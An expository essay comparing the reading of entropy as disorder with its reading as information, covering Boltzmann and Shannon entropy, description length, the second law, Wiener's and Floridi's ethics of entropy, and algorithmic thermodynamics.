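# Is entropy good or bad for an intelligent agent? Entropy as disorder, entropy as accumulated information, and the goals each reading suggests

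## What entropy measures and the two ways of reading it

Physicists introduced entropy in the nineteenth century to describe the limits of steam engines, and engineers took it up in the twentieth to measure uncertainty in messages. It has since entered arguments about what an intelligent agent should want, where people read it in two opposite ways. On one view, entropy is decay. The world becomes more disordered on its own, and an intelligent agent should resist this. On the other view, entropy is information. The world contains more of it every day, and an agent has no obvious reason to resist the increase and perhaps some reason to contribute to it.

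The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the disorder reading in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2016). He holds that the growth of entropy sets "the ultimate purpose of life, mind, and human striving", which is to use energy and knowledge to keep some parts of the world in good order. The information reading appears in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009), which describes entropy as the total information in a system. On this reading, an observer takes in only a small part of that information, and the observer's ignorance grows as the information does. Both sides can agree on nearly all of the mathematics, which starts with counting.

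### Counting arrangements

A row of a hundred coins can be described completely, by listing the face each coin shows, or coarsely, by giving a summary such as the number of heads. Physicists call the complete description a microstate and the coarse one a macrostate. Many different microstates can share the same macrostate. For a gas, the macrostate is its temperature, pressure and volume, and the microstate is the position and momentum of every molecule, which nobody can write down.

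In the 1870s the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann tied the entropy of a macrostate to the number of microstates compatible with it. If that number is W, the entropy is

S = k log W

where k, Boltzmann's constant, is about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin and converts a pure count into the units that engineers use for heat and temperature. Boltzmann's tombstone in Vienna bears the formula, although, as Bawden and Robinson (2014), in *A few exciting words*, point out, it was Max Planck who put it in this form. The logarithm makes entropies add. Two separate rows of coins have W₁ × W₂ arrangements between them, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Drop the constant, take the logarithm to base 2, and the entropy comes out in bits, one bit being the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

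| What one knows about the row | Arrangements that fit | Entropy | Shortfall from the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 1 | 0 bits | 100 bits |
| 99 heads | 100 | 6.6 bits | 93.4 bits |
| 90 heads | about 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 bits | 56 bits |
| 50 heads | about 10²⁹ | 96 bits | 4 bits |
| nothing | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 bits | 0 bits |

The last column is the negentropy, the amount by which the entropy falls short of its maximum. The essay *Introduction to abstract entropy* gives the example of a 3-kilobyte file that compresses without loss to 1 kilobyte, and so has about 1 kilobyte of entropy and 2 of negentropy. Erwin Schrödinger wrote in *What is Life?* (1944) that an organism feeds on "negative entropy", and the word negentropy derives from that phrase. *Can entropy be defined for, and the Second Law applied to living systems?* (2017) objects that entropy is positive by definition,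 so only a change in it can be negative, and prefers to speak of low entropy. The objection does not apply to negentropy as defined here, because entropy can fall short of its maximum without being negative.

Boltzmann's count treats every arrangement as equally likely. The American mathematician Claude Shannon dropped that condition in 1948. Learning that an event of probability p has happened yields −log₂ p bits, so that three fair coins landing heads, tails, heads, an event of probability one in eight, yield three. Shannon's entropy is the average of this quantity over everything that might happen:

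H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

When there are W equally likely possibilities, each pᵢ is 1/W and the sum equals log₂ W, which is Boltzmann's count again. When some possibilities are likelier than others, the entropy is lower. A hundred fair coins carry 100 bits, while a hundred trick coins that each land heads 99 times in 100 carry about 8, because a good guesser will seldom be wrong about any of them. *Introduction to abstract entropy* explains entropy through a guessing game in which each player asks yes-or-no questions to find the card the other has picked. When the cards are equally likely, the best question rules out half of them. If the opponent picks the Susan card half the time, the best first question is whether the card is Susan.

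For the row with fifty heads, the 96 bits measure the information that someone who knows only the number of heads still lacks, and also what that person would learn by looking at the row. The mathematical physicist Baez (2024) prefers the first description and calls entropy the information that we do not have about a situation but could in principle get. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* gives both descriptions, one from the observer's point of view and one from the system's. Authors who agree on the formula can therefore call a rise in entropy either a loss or a gain of information. In 1948, Shannon and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave information opposite signs relative to entropy.

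Someone who has already looked at every coin is missing no information, so for that person the entropy is zero. Entropy therefore depends on which distinctions an observer can draw. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Entropy?* (2024) describes a thought experiment by the American physicist E. T. Jaynes, who imagined two kinds of argon that no existing instrument could tell apart. When the divider between them is removed, the entropy stays the same, as far as anyone can calculate. Years later, a chemist discovers a new element, "whifnium", in which only one of the two kinds dissolves. The gases have not changed, but mixing them now counts as a rise in entropy, and the chemist can build a piston that draws useful work from it.

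### Description length

Counting gives the entropy of a macrostate, so someone has to choose the macrostates first. Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, applies to a single object. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an exact description of the object. A million zeros have a short description length because a line of code a few dozen characters long can print them. For the record of a million fair coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself, so its description length is about a million bits. Baez notes that description length depends only slightly on the programming language.

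Counting also shows that nearly all long strings can barely be compressed. There are twice as many binary strings of any given length as there are strings one bit shorter. The programs that are at least ten bits shorter than a million bits therefore number fewer than one for every five hundred strings of a million bits, so most of those strings have no description that short.

A string can look random and still have a short description. The first million binary digits of pi look like coin flips, yet a short program produces them. Boltzmann's entropy and description length can also disagree about the same coins. A row of fifty heads followed by fifty tails belongs to the macrostate "fifty heads", which has a Boltzmann entropy of 96 bits, but the row itself can be described in a few words. Physicists have used description length to define an entropy for individual physical states, called algorithmic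 entropy. According to Hutter and Ebtekar (2025), it doesn't require choosing macrostates or probabilities in advance.

Description length is the most literal form of the information reading, since a world with more entropy takes longer to describe. But information in this sense need not be useful. A million coin flips come close to the greatest description length possible for a string of that size, yet all anyone can learn from them is how the coins fell. Bawden and Robinson make the same point about Shannon's measure, under which a message with high information content may be useful or may be nonsense. Anyone who wants more entropy because information is valuable has to explain why this kind of information is valuable.

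### The second law

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges no energy with its surroundings, tends not to decrease. The philosopher of physics Lena Zuchowski, in *From Randomness and Entropy to the Arrow of Time* (2024), distinguishes two versions of the law. The empirical version generalises from the observation that in isolated systems heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones and gases spread out, and nobody has seen the reverse. The statistical version follows from Boltzmann's count and the further assumption that the system is about equally likely to reach any of its microstates.

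Suppose we shake a row of a hundred coins in a box hard enough that every arrangement becomes equally likely. The chance of a hundred heads is one in about 1.3 × 10³⁰, while the chance of between forty and sixty heads is about 96 per cent. Mixed rows are more likely only because there are more of them. If the coins start out all heads, the number of heads will drop towards fifty and then fluctuate slightly around it. If they start with fifty heads, there is no steady rise in entropy. Zuchowski notes that the statistical law likewise predicts a long rise in entropy only for a system that begins in a low-entropy state, and that it allows occasional dips. A glass of water has something like 10²⁵ molecules, so dips large enough to notice are too rare to expect to see.

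The rise in entropy also depends on how coarse the description is. According to Quanta Magazine, an observer with unlimited computing power who followed every particle in the universe would find that entropy stays constant, because they would never lose track of anything. On this account, saying that the information in the world grows means that a coarse description leaves out more detail over time.

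None of this stops entropy from falling somewhere. Split an isolated system into a part and the rest. The total cannot go down, so

ΔS(part) + ΔS(rest) ≥ 0

and if the part loses some amount of entropy, the rest must gain at least as much. Take a refrigerator. The entropy that a body gives up with heat is the heat divided by the absolute temperature, so an interior at 275 kelvin that gives up 1,000 joules loses about 3.64 joules per kelvin. The kitchen, at 295 kelvin, must gain at least that, which takes about 1,073 joules of heat. The motor has to supply the missing 73 joules, and a real motor supplies more. The food gets colder and the kitchen gets warmer by a larger amount of heat.

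Advice to reduce entropy therefore needs to specify the system it applies to. An agent can reduce entropy inside a refrigerator, a cell or a city, but only by increasing it outside. In an isolated world, an agent can at most slow the rise in total entropy.

### Why "disorder" is a loose gloss

People link low entropy with order because orderly arrangements are rare. Of the roughly 10³⁰ possible rows of coins, very few have a pattern a person would notice, and random change nearly always leads from a small set of arrangements to a large one. Pinker makes the same argument, except that his small set is the arrangements people find useful.

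A useful arrangement can also be untidy. Suppose that a row of a hundred coins encodes the combination of a safe. The row looks random, but the owner needs it and would have no use for a hundred heads. Shaking the box will still almost certainly destroy it. Counting the possible arrangements explains why this is likely, but it is a loss only because the owner wanted that row, which is not something the second law covers.

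Apart from any question of value, equating entropy with disorder can get the physics backwards. Zuchowski cites the physicist Daan Frenkel's work on hard, rod-shaped particles packed closely together. In the liquid state, the rods lie at all angles and get in each other's way. In the crystalline state, they line up and look more ordered. Lining up lowers entropy because the rods no longer point in every direction, but it also gives each rod more room to move, which raises entropy by a larger amount. The crystal therefore has higher entropy, and the rods become more ordered as entropy increases. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) cites the same effect in liquid crystals, whose transition to an aligned state Lars Onsager studied. *On the statistical mechanics of life* (2019) adds snow and frost, which also form through a process that raises total entropy, and concludes that the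 popular picture of life as a local fight against entropy is misleading.

Another problem is scale, because the visible arrangement of objects accounts for very little of their thermodynamic entropy. HyperPhysics' *Entropy as Time's Arrow*, a teaching page, compares a neat stack of bricks with a jumbled pile at the same temperature and finds their entropies almost identical, since nearly all of the entropy lies in the motion of molecules inside the bricks. Similarly, a person tidying a room changes its thermodynamic entropy mainly through breath and body heat. Baez calculates that hydrogen gas at room temperature and pressure has about 23 bits of entropy per molecule. The entropy difference between a row of a hundred heads and a row with fifty is 96 bits, about the entropy of four hydrogen molecules.

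Some philosophers still defend the word "disorder". Zuchowski uses it for an abstract property, the spread of a system over the physically relevant possibilities, and doesn't claim that this will match how disordered the system looks. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* accepts the equation of entropy with disorder only as a tautology, in which "disorder" is another name for entropy. On either view, the everyday dislike of mess is not a reason to dislike entropy.

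### Whose entropy

Shannon's formula applies to any set of probabilities, so the same system can have more than one entropy. *The Physics of Information* (2007) gives the example of a crystallising substance. As it crystallises, its thermodynamic entropy can rise while its "spatial order entropy", designed to track how regularly the particles are arranged, drops sharply. The word "entropy" therefore means little until the writer specifies what the probabilities describe, and proposals about intelligent agents have used it for at least four different things.

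The second law of thermodynamics governs the entropy of the physical world. State entropy measures how evenly an agent's experience is spread over many states, so it is low when the agent keeps returning to a few. Path entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over possible future trajectories. Policy entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads probability over its next actions.

A small example shows how the two readings differ. A robot has ten coins on a tray and ten buttons, each of which turns over one coin. The coins have 1,024 possible arrangements of heads and tails, and the states the robot experiences are the arrangements it sees.

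| What the robot does | State entropy, over a long run | Path entropy of the tray, next five steps | Policy entropy, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works through all 1,024 arrangements in a fixed order | 10 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Presses buttons at random | 10 bits | 16.6 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Presses buttons at random, with the wires cut | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3.3 bits |

The robot that presses the buttons in a fixed order sees every arrangement the tray can show, even though its actions are completely predictable. The robot with the cut wires presses its ten buttons as unpredictably as possible but always sees the same arrangement. In every case the motor warms the room, which produces far more physical entropy than any figure in the table.

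A judgment that one of these quantities is good or bad may not apply to the others. An engineer who wants the robot to explore has a reason to raise its state entropy, and one who wants it to be predictable has a reason to lower its policy entropy. The fixed order satisfies both goals, and neither goal concerns the heat in the room.

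## Entropy as evil: Wiener's cybernetics and Floridi's information ethics

In 1948, Shannon and Wiener published measures of information that were almost the same apart from the sign. Shannon, who studied the coding of messages, equated information with entropy, while Wiener, who was founding cybernetics, a general science of control in animals and machines, equated it with negative entropy. Wiener later described entropy as a kind of evil, and at the end of the century the philosopher Luciano Floridi built an ethical theory on four rules against it.

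### One message, two signs

Suppose a friend draws one of eight equally likely cards and sends its name by text message. The message arrives garbled, so the receiver can tell only that the card is one of two. A second, clear message then identifies the card.

| Stage | Cards still possible | Receiver's uncertainty | Information, Shannon's sign | Information, Wiener's sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits | −3 bits |
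| After the garbled message | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 bit |
| After the clear message | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Shannon's figure measures what the receiver has yet to learn, while Wiener's measures what the receiver already knows, so it rises as the uncertainty falls. Wiener's numbers are negative only because complete knowledge counts as zero. Adding three bits to each gives 0, 2 and 3, which is the negentropy. The garbled message delivers two bits under either convention, 3 − 1 in Shannon's column and −1 − (−3) in Wiener's.

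Shannon knew this and called the disagreement a sort of "mathematical pun", according to a history that Bawden and Robinson quote. He explained to Wiener that choosing from a larger set produces more information, and that for the same reason an onlooker knows less about the situation before the choice is made.

Wiener and Shannon agreed about the information in a single message. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) describes this information as the negative of the message's entropy and also as the negative logarithm of its probability, which is Shannon's −log₂ p. Wiener adds that a more probable message gives less information, which is why clichés are less illuminating than great poems. Bawden and Robinson are therefore wrong when they write at one point that for Wiener a more surprising message contains less information.

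The French physicist Léon Brillouin used Wiener's sign convention to derive a series of physical results. Bawden and Robinson cite a 1968 analysis which found that his proofs work equally well with the signs reversed. The choice of sign therefore doesn't affect the physics, but it does affect how people tend to describe noise. When static corrupts a telegram, the uncertainty goes up, and Shannon's expositor Warren Weaver accepted the strange consequence that the telegram has become more informative. Wiener, by contrast, held that no operation on a message can gain information on average, and he regarded this as an application of the second law of thermodynamics to engineering.

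The British engineer D. A. Bell, who sided with Wiener, gave the example of a printer breaking up the type for *Hamlet*. He said that this increases entropy and loses information. Someone who followed Shannon could answer that the jumbled type takes longer to describe than the play did. Both would be right, but neither sign convention explains why they would both rather have the play.

### What organisms eat

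Schrödinger put a minus sign on entropy before Wiener did, in the 1943 Dublin lectures on biology that became *What is Life?*. He asked how organisms stay orderly while the universe around them becomes less so. He wrote entropy as k log D, where D measures the disorder among a body's atoms. Its inverse, 1/D, can be taken as a measure of order, and since log(1/D) = −log D, negative entropy is also a measure of order.

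That is all Schrödinger meant by "negative entropy". An adult animal gives off about as much energy as it eats, so it can't be living on a net gain of energy. On his account, it lives on the difference in order between what it takes in and what it gives off. Animals get their order from the well-ordered materials in food, and plants get theirs from sunlight. The account loosely equates entropy with disorder, but the entropy balance it describes doesn't depend on that word. It explains what an organism must do to stay alive but doesn't address whether staying alive has any value.

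### Wiener's enclaves

In his preface, Wiener describes a universe that drifts from organisation towards "chaos and sameness", with local enclaves in which organisation increases for a while. Life exists in some of these enclaves. In his view machines belong there too, because they can use feedback, which means that a machine is controlled by its actual performance instead of its expected performance. His example is a lift. If the outer door opens whenever someone has ordered the lift to that floor, sooner or later the lift will be late and a passenger will step into an empty shaft. If the door opens only when a sensor registers that the lift has arrived, a late lift does no harm. Wiener calls the effect of such feedback a temporary and local reversal of the normal direction of entropy.

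This treats the physics rather loosely. The sensor makes the outcome more predictable, but the motor still warms the building as before. Wiener knew that some readers doubted whether entropy and biological disorganisation were the same thing, and he says in a footnote that he will have to evaluate their criticisms "sooner or later". For the time being, he assumes that they are the same quantity in different kinds of systems.

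Wiener takes his moral language about entropy from theology. He writes that we may consider the random element in the world evil "without too violent a figure of speech", and he means evil in St Augustine's sense, an incompleteness, rather than the hostile power of the Manichaeans. In *Progress and Entropy*, the book's second chapter, he calls disorganisation the scientist's "arch enemy" and asks which sort of devil it is. A Manichaean devil bluffs and changes its tactics when someone begins to see through them. Nature is hard to decode but does not do this, so a physicist can take as long as an experiment needs. On this view, entropy is evil in the way that ignorance or decay is, without anyone intending it.

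Wiener's clearest statement of what people should do about entropy is in a passage that Steve Heims quotes in his introduction to the 1989 reprint. Wiener says that our main obligation is to set up "arbitrary enclaves of order and system", knowing that they will not last. By calling them "arbitrary", he concedes that the second law does not determine which enclaves to build. In *Progress and Entropy*, he writes that whether the law is grounds for pessimism depends on how much importance we give to the universe at large and how much to the islands of decreasing entropy within it. We give more to the islands because we are one of them and live among others. He hopes that we may "succeed in framing our values" so that the brief accident of human life counts as all-important, and he compares humanity to shipwrecked passengers who can still behave decently. Physics describes our situation, but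 Wiener's response to it rests on a decision about what to care about.

Wiener wanted responsiveness, or something close to it, rather than order as such, and many low-entropy arrangements lack it. He describes the little figures that dance on top of a music box, which have no chance of departing from their pattern. Their movements have no entropy, and he calls them "blind, deaf, and dumb". A kitten, by contrast, looks up when he calls. An organisation in which all orders come from above and none return might also be very orderly, but Wiener protested against this ideal in the first edition of the book, attributing it to fascists and to strong men in business and government.

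### Floridi's four principles

Floridi (1999), in *Information ethics*, set out to give computer ethics a philosophical foundation. He starts by describing everything as an informational object, meaning a package of data about a thing's state together with the rules for how it behaves. A chess pawn, for example, consists of a colour, a position and a few rules about moving and capturing. If the wooden piece goes missing, the players can use a cork and the game loses nothing. Databases, statues, rivers and people are all informational objects in this sense, and Floridi calls the totality of them, with their relations and processes, the infosphere. His four principles tell an agent what to do about entropy there:

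0. Do not cause it.
1. Prevent it.
2. Remove it.
3. Promote the welfare of the infosphere by extending, improving and enriching it.

An agent deserves more blame for breaking a lower-numbered principle, and it earns praise only if it keeps principle 0 and at least one of the others.

Entropy in these principles means any destruction, corruption, pollution or depletion of informational objects. Floridi writes in *Information Ethics, Its Nature and Scope* that it is "most emphatically not" the thermodynamic kind. He had explained in a footnote to the 1999 paper that Shannon's measure ignores meaning, whereas he is concerned with meaningful content. He keeps Wiener's sign convention, however, so information increases and entropy decreases as the infosphere becomes richer in meaningful content.

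Floridi also has a practical reason to avoid the physical definition of entropy. Every action produces some thermodynamic entropy, if only as heat, so nobody could keep principle 0 if it referred to physical entropy. He writes in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* that his law does not require an "impossible and ridiculous struggle against thermodynamics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes his theory from Wiener's, which uses the entropy of physics and gives no rights to stones or databases. Floridi's verdict on entropy follows directly from his definition of it as damage, but he still has to show that damage to any object at all is bad.

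### Deleting an archive

The principles apply to software as well as to people. Floridi defines a moral agent as a system that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state, can change its own rules through experience, and can cause good or evil. He calls such a system accountable but not responsible, since responsibility requires intentions and consciousness.

Suppose a program that manages a library's storage has orders to free space and finds an archive that looks like a duplicate of another. If the copy really is useless, deleting it removes entropy and satisfies principle 2, although destroying an informational object seems at first to break principle 0. Floridi dismisses as "just too silly" the idea that destroying an old copy of a database is a moral crime in itself. In the 1999 paper he lists redundancy as a form of entropy, and the elimination of useless redundancy as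 an improvement.

Much then depends on what counts as "useless". The same list includes safety from loss among the things an agent should protect, and a spare copy provides it. The program would have to compare the two archives item by item, check whether the other one is on a failing disk, and keep the duplicate if it is. It would also have to check the contents, because keeping some files can be a fault. Under the heading of currency, Floridi mentions an American statute that limits how long certain arrest records may be kept.

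The answer changes if the archive is the only one. Floridi imagines two worlds that are identical except that a unique database survives in only one of them. He says the world with the database is better, though perhaps only very slightly.

The example also shows how much Floridi's entropy differs from the other kinds. Floridi counts redundancy as entropy, whereas in Shannon's theory a source with more redundancy has less entropy, because redundancy is a shortfall from the maximum. Measured by description length, a second identical copy adds almost no information, because "the same again" is a short instruction. If the program overwrote the unique archive with random digits, the contents of the disk would take longer to describe. An agent that wanted as much information in the world as possible, in this literal sense, would therefore have a reason to overwrite the archive, even though Floridi's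 principles would count that as plain destruction.

### Why should a database matter?

In his 2002 paper on intrinsic value, Floridi considers an objection drawn from the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor. Taylor held that a thing has intrinsic value only if it has a good of its own, so that it can benefit or be harmed. A tree has a good of its own, but a database does not seem to.

Floridi objects that a company or a political party would pass this test because it pursues goals, while the two giant Buddha statues near Bamiyan, in Afghanistan, would fail, even though he thinks they deserved respect. He therefore replaces "benefit" and "harm" with the broader terms "enhancement" and "damage". Everything that exists passes his revised test, which asks whether a thing's existence, rather than its flourishing, is good.

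The repair is circular, because one of its premises is that a thing's existence as the thing it is counts as good, and anyone who doubts that databases have intrinsic worth will doubt this too. Floridi has a separate argument that does not rely on the premise. He imagines a person, Mary, and takes away her attributes one at a time. Her corpse has neither reason nor life, yet most people think it wrong to abuse it, just as Apollo in the *Iliad* thinks it wrong of Achilles to abuse Hector's corpse. If Mary still deserves respect without reason or life, Floridi sees no good reason to require anything more than existence.

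But Hector had a father who wanted the body back, and the Buddhas had admirers, so perhaps our duties in such cases are to people. The 1999 paper contains an example meant to rule this out. A boy plays in a dumping ground that nobody visits, throwing stones at the windscreens of abandoned cars that nobody will ever want. Floridi says most of us would disapprove, and he argues that rival theories cannot explain why, since no one suffers, the boy is happy, he would gladly let everyone else join in, and the game won't necessarily spoil his character. Floridi's own explanation is that the boy fails to respect the cars and pointlessly increases entropy. The argument will persuade only readers who share the disapproval, and some of them may still disapprove because of what the game suggests about the boy's character, despite Floridi's stipulation.

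Capurro, in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, attacks the account of reality behind Floridi's ethics and calls the infosphere "nothing but a Platonic phantasy". Floridi would accept the label "Platonic", since he describes his own approach as Platonist. He argues more generally that every ethical theory rests on some account of what exists, and that theories built on happiness, duty or life also start from disputable first principles. That is true, and it means his theory assumes that informational objects have worth.

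### When objects compete

If everything has some moral worth, nearly every action harms something that has it, as when a surgeon destroys tissue or a builder destroys a meadow. Floridi answers that an object's worth merely as an informational object is minimal and that other considerations can override it. His injunction is "Respect information objects for their own sake, if you can", and he points out that environmental ethics accepts culling. He also ranks objects, giving the greatest dignity to those able to understand the infosphere and deliberately improve it. The 1999 paper includes human beings and "full-AI robots" in this class. Under this ranking, a rescuer who can save either a person or a unique archive from a fire should save the person.

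The ranking does not help an agent choose between two archives. The 1999 paper does offer something like a formula. Most of the actions we call good cause some entropy, and they have positive value if the information they add exceeds the entropy they cause. The paper gives no unit for this comparison, and in it Floridi strongly doubts that quantities can play more than a conceptual role in solving moral problems. He also writes that an increase in entropy may be inevitable but is never morally justified, so an agent who chooses correctly between two archives still does something wrong.

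Floridi and Sanders tried to make the idea more exact in *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics*. They define evil actions as those that move things up an "entropy ordering", and in the section *Entropy-based Information Ethics* they limit the attempt to cyberspace. An ordering needs no units because it only ranks states from better to worse. But someone still has to decide where each archive ranks, which was the original difficulty.

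A further objection is that the theory lets other considerations override the worth of objects, so it may be correct yet make no difference if some weightier concern is always present. Floridi denies that there always is one. He says the principles still offer minimal guidance where human and biological interests offer none, and he accepts that the theory will prove its value only if its applications are fruitful. For the storage program, this means a modest default of not destroying the last copy when no other consideration counts either way.

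### Fighting entropy or partnering with it

The idea that living well means resisting entropy returned in January 2026, this time in its physical sense, in *The Mattering Instinct*, by the philosopher Rebecca Newberger Goldstein. She traces the human longing to know that we matter to the second law of thermodynamics. In passages quoted in Wise's *Entropitarianism*, she holds that all living systems, from bacteria to us, must spend energy on "locally resisting the law of entropy", and that this is why they matter to themselves. She says in a podcast interview, *The Mattering Instinct (with Rebecca Newberger Goldstein)*, that entropy always wins in the end and that until then you are resisting, which is much the same position as that of Wiener's shipwrecked passengers.

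The physicist Nicole Yunger Halpern replied in April 2026 with a post on the blog Quantum Frontiers, *How I learned to stop worrying and…no, I've always adored entropy*. She agrees with Goldstein that a body has to keep its own entropy low to survive, but she objects to describing this as a fight against entropy. Organisms keep their entropy low by producing a larger amount in their surroundings, so she prefers to say that we "partner with entropy". She imagines a worker at a desalination plant who lowers the entropy of salt water by separating it into fresh water and a small heap of salt. Meanwhile, the worker's body breaks down breakfast and gives off heat, which raises the entropy of the air by more.

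Goldstein would not deny any of this, and Wise notes that she knows resisting entropy also produces it. Heims had proposed a similar change of tone in his 1989 introduction to Wiener. He cited work by the chemist Ilya Prigogine and his colleagues on patterns that form spontaneously in systems far from equilibrium, and suggested that building order might be less a heroic struggle and more a co-operative effort.

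Goldstein describes the water and Yunger Halpern describes the air, which are different parts of one process. Some of Yunger Halpern's reasons for adoring entropy are about the concept rather than the heat: it helps explain why time flows, quantifies uncertainty, and sets limits on how efficiently we can communicate. None of these is a reason to produce more entropy. If a better plant made the same fresh water and warmed the air less, the city would lose nothing. Lowering entropy isn't an aim in itself either. Sorting the sand on a beach by grain size would also make part of the world more orderly, but it wouldn't provide the water the city needs.

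## The second law as growth of the information needed to describe the world

Wiener, Floridi and Goldstein all begin from the disorder reading. Since the 1980s, physicists and computer scientists have worked out a more exact form of the information reading. In this form, the second law is that the shortest complete description of the world's present state gets longer over time.

### An entropy for a single state

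Boltzmann and Shannon defined entropy over a range of possible states, so a state known exactly has zero entropy. In 1982 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed using a state's description length as its entropy. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) traces his proposal to a thought experiment in which compressible data serve as fuel for physical work.

Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, developed the idea into a physical theory, but his definition depended on which measurements an observer had made. The computer scientist Péter Gács removed that dependence in 1994 by settling beforehand how finely to describe the system. This takes a coarse-graining, which is a division of all the exact states into cells. A description then only has to identify the right cell, and the algorithmic entropy of a cell x is

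S(x) = K(x) + log π(x)

Here K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the cell's label, and π(x) is the size of the cell. For coins, the size is the number of arrangements in the cell, and for a gas it is the volume of positions and momenta the cell covers. K(x) counts the bits needed to identify the cell, and log π(x), taken to base 2, counts the further bits needed to pick out one arrangement inside it.

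If "fifty heads out of a hundred" is a single cell, its label takes only a few bits, and the 96 bits of Boltzmann's count come from log π(x). If each sequence of heads and tails has its own cell, log π(x) is zero and the entropy is all description length. Such small cells suit a computer memory, where every setting matters. Large cells suit a tank of water at a steady temperature. According to Ebtekar and Hutter, even a hundred readings such as temperature and pressure, each to a dozen digits, take only a few thousand bits, so the entropy of a large cell is nearly the same as Boltzmann's.

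The formula needs both terms when cells differ in size. Ebtekar and Hutter describe a system that alternates between one large cell and a random choice among m small ones. When the system enters a small cell, K(x) rises by log m and log π(x) falls by the same amount. Both changes reverse when it leaves, so the sum stays level.

### Where the new bits come from

If a description leaves nothing out and the laws of physics are reversible, the description hardly grows. Reversible means that every exact state has one possible successor and one possible predecessor. A program for the starting state becomes a program for today's state once we add the laws and the number of steps to run them for. Running the laws backwards turns a program for today's state into one for the starting state. The two description lengths therefore differ by at most the number of bits needed to state the laws and the elapsed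 time. Ebtekar and Hutter find that 219 bits are enough to state the age of the universe in Planck times, a unit of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds.

In *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics*, Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015) hoped to derive the second law from exact dynamics, using an entropy that depends on neither missing knowledge nor a choice of macrostates. They attributed the rise in entropy to the initial state and the laws sharing no information. Ebtekar and Hutter accept their inequality but add that the rise cannot exceed the description length of the laws, so any laws short enough to write down allow only a rise too small to measure.

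So the growth has to come from the detail that the cells leave out. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (Ebtekar, 2021) explains how, using the baker's map. The map stretches a square sideways, squashes it to keep its area the same, then cuts it up and stacks the pieces. With a tenfold stretch, the point at x = 0.3719 and y = 0.5 moves to x = 0.719 and y = 0.35, and then to x = 0.19 and y = 0.735. Each step moves the first decimal digit of x to the front of y's decimal digits.

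An observer who can read only the first digit of each coordinate sees x begin with 3, then 7, then 1, and can't predict the next digit because it is still too far to the right to read. Old digits move to the right through y until they are out of sight. The exact point never gains or loses a digit, yet the coarse view looks like a series of random draws. Colliding molecules behave similarly, since a tiny difference in the angle of one collision becomes a large difference a few collisions later.

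The map has no preferred direction of time, because swapping x and y turns it into its own reverse. The direction comes from the starting point, which Ebtekar draws from a smooth probability distribution. In this model, entropy tends to a maximum both before and after the initial moment.

In their general theory, Ebtekar and Hutter assume that the probability of moving to each cell depends only on the present cell. Toy systems related to the baker's map satisfy this assumption exactly, but it is an open problem which real systems satisfy it approximately. They therefore derive the second law from an assumption about coarse-graining rather than from the laws of motion alone.

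### A thousand coins

Suppose a thousand coins lie in a row, all heads. At each step someone tosses the next coin, working from left to right and returning to the first coin after the last. Only two operations on a coin are reversible, leaving it and turning it over, and a toss picks one of them with equal chances. Digits from the baker's map could make the choice instead, with an odd digit meaning "turn it over".

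At the start, one short instruction describes the row. After ten tosses the row might begin tails, heads, heads, tails, tails, and the shortest description usually lists the ten faces and adds that the rest are heads. The table gives typical figures and ignores the few dozen bits that such instructions take.

| Tosses so far | Heads, on average | Description length of the row | Missing information, for someone who looked away | Missing information, for someone who watched |
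|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | about 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 | 995 | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| 100 | 950 | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits |
| 500 | 750 | 500 bits | 500 bits | 0 bits |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |
| 5,000 | 500 | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |

Each toss adds a bit until every coin has been tossed once. After that, a new result only replaces an old one. Halfway through, Boltzmann's count would give a higher figure, about 806 bits, because it includes every row with exactly 750 heads. Most of those rows have tails scattered along their whole length, while in this row the right-hand half is still all heads.

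The description can also get shorter by luck, since all thousand tosses might land heads. But few rows have short descriptions, so once every coin has been tossed, the chance that the row's description is n bits short of a thousand is at most about one in 2ⁿ, or one in a million for 20 bits.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proved a much more general result, called randomness conservation, which holds from any starting state. The argument is simplest when all cells have the same size. Suppose state x leads to state y with probability p. Reversible laws limit how many states can lead to y, so at most 1/p states do so with probability p or more. A description of y plus about log(1/p) bits is therefore enough to identify x. If y were far simpler than x and p were not tiny, this would be a shorter description of x than its shortest one, which is impossible.

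Ebtekar and Hutter show, by summing over the possible outcomes, that the chance that entropy will fall by more than n bits is below 2⁻ⁿ, apart from a small constant and the number of bits needed to state the laws and the elapsed time. A fall of a thousand bits, which is only about 10⁻²⁰ joules per kelvin, is already practically impossible.

Algorithmic entropy does sometimes fall. *Uniform Tests and Algorithmic Thermodynamic Entropy* (2023) proves that it must fluctuate as a system evolves, with larger fluctuations rarer than small ones. But Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that over 10 to the power of 10²⁰ steps, whether those steps are seconds or years, the largest fall would almost certainly stay under 0.013 joules per kelvin.

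### Choosing a computer and choosing the cells

Description length depends on the programming language, but choosing between practical languages barely changes the entropy of a gas. The lengths measured on two computers differ by no more than the length of a program that translates between their languages. Ebtekar and Hutter deliberately assume very long translators, which fill 12 gibibytes even after compression, more than any practical one they know of. One bit corresponds to 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, so switching computers would change the entropy of any system by at most 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. The refrigerator interior that gave up 1,000 joules of heat lost over three trillion times that much entropy.

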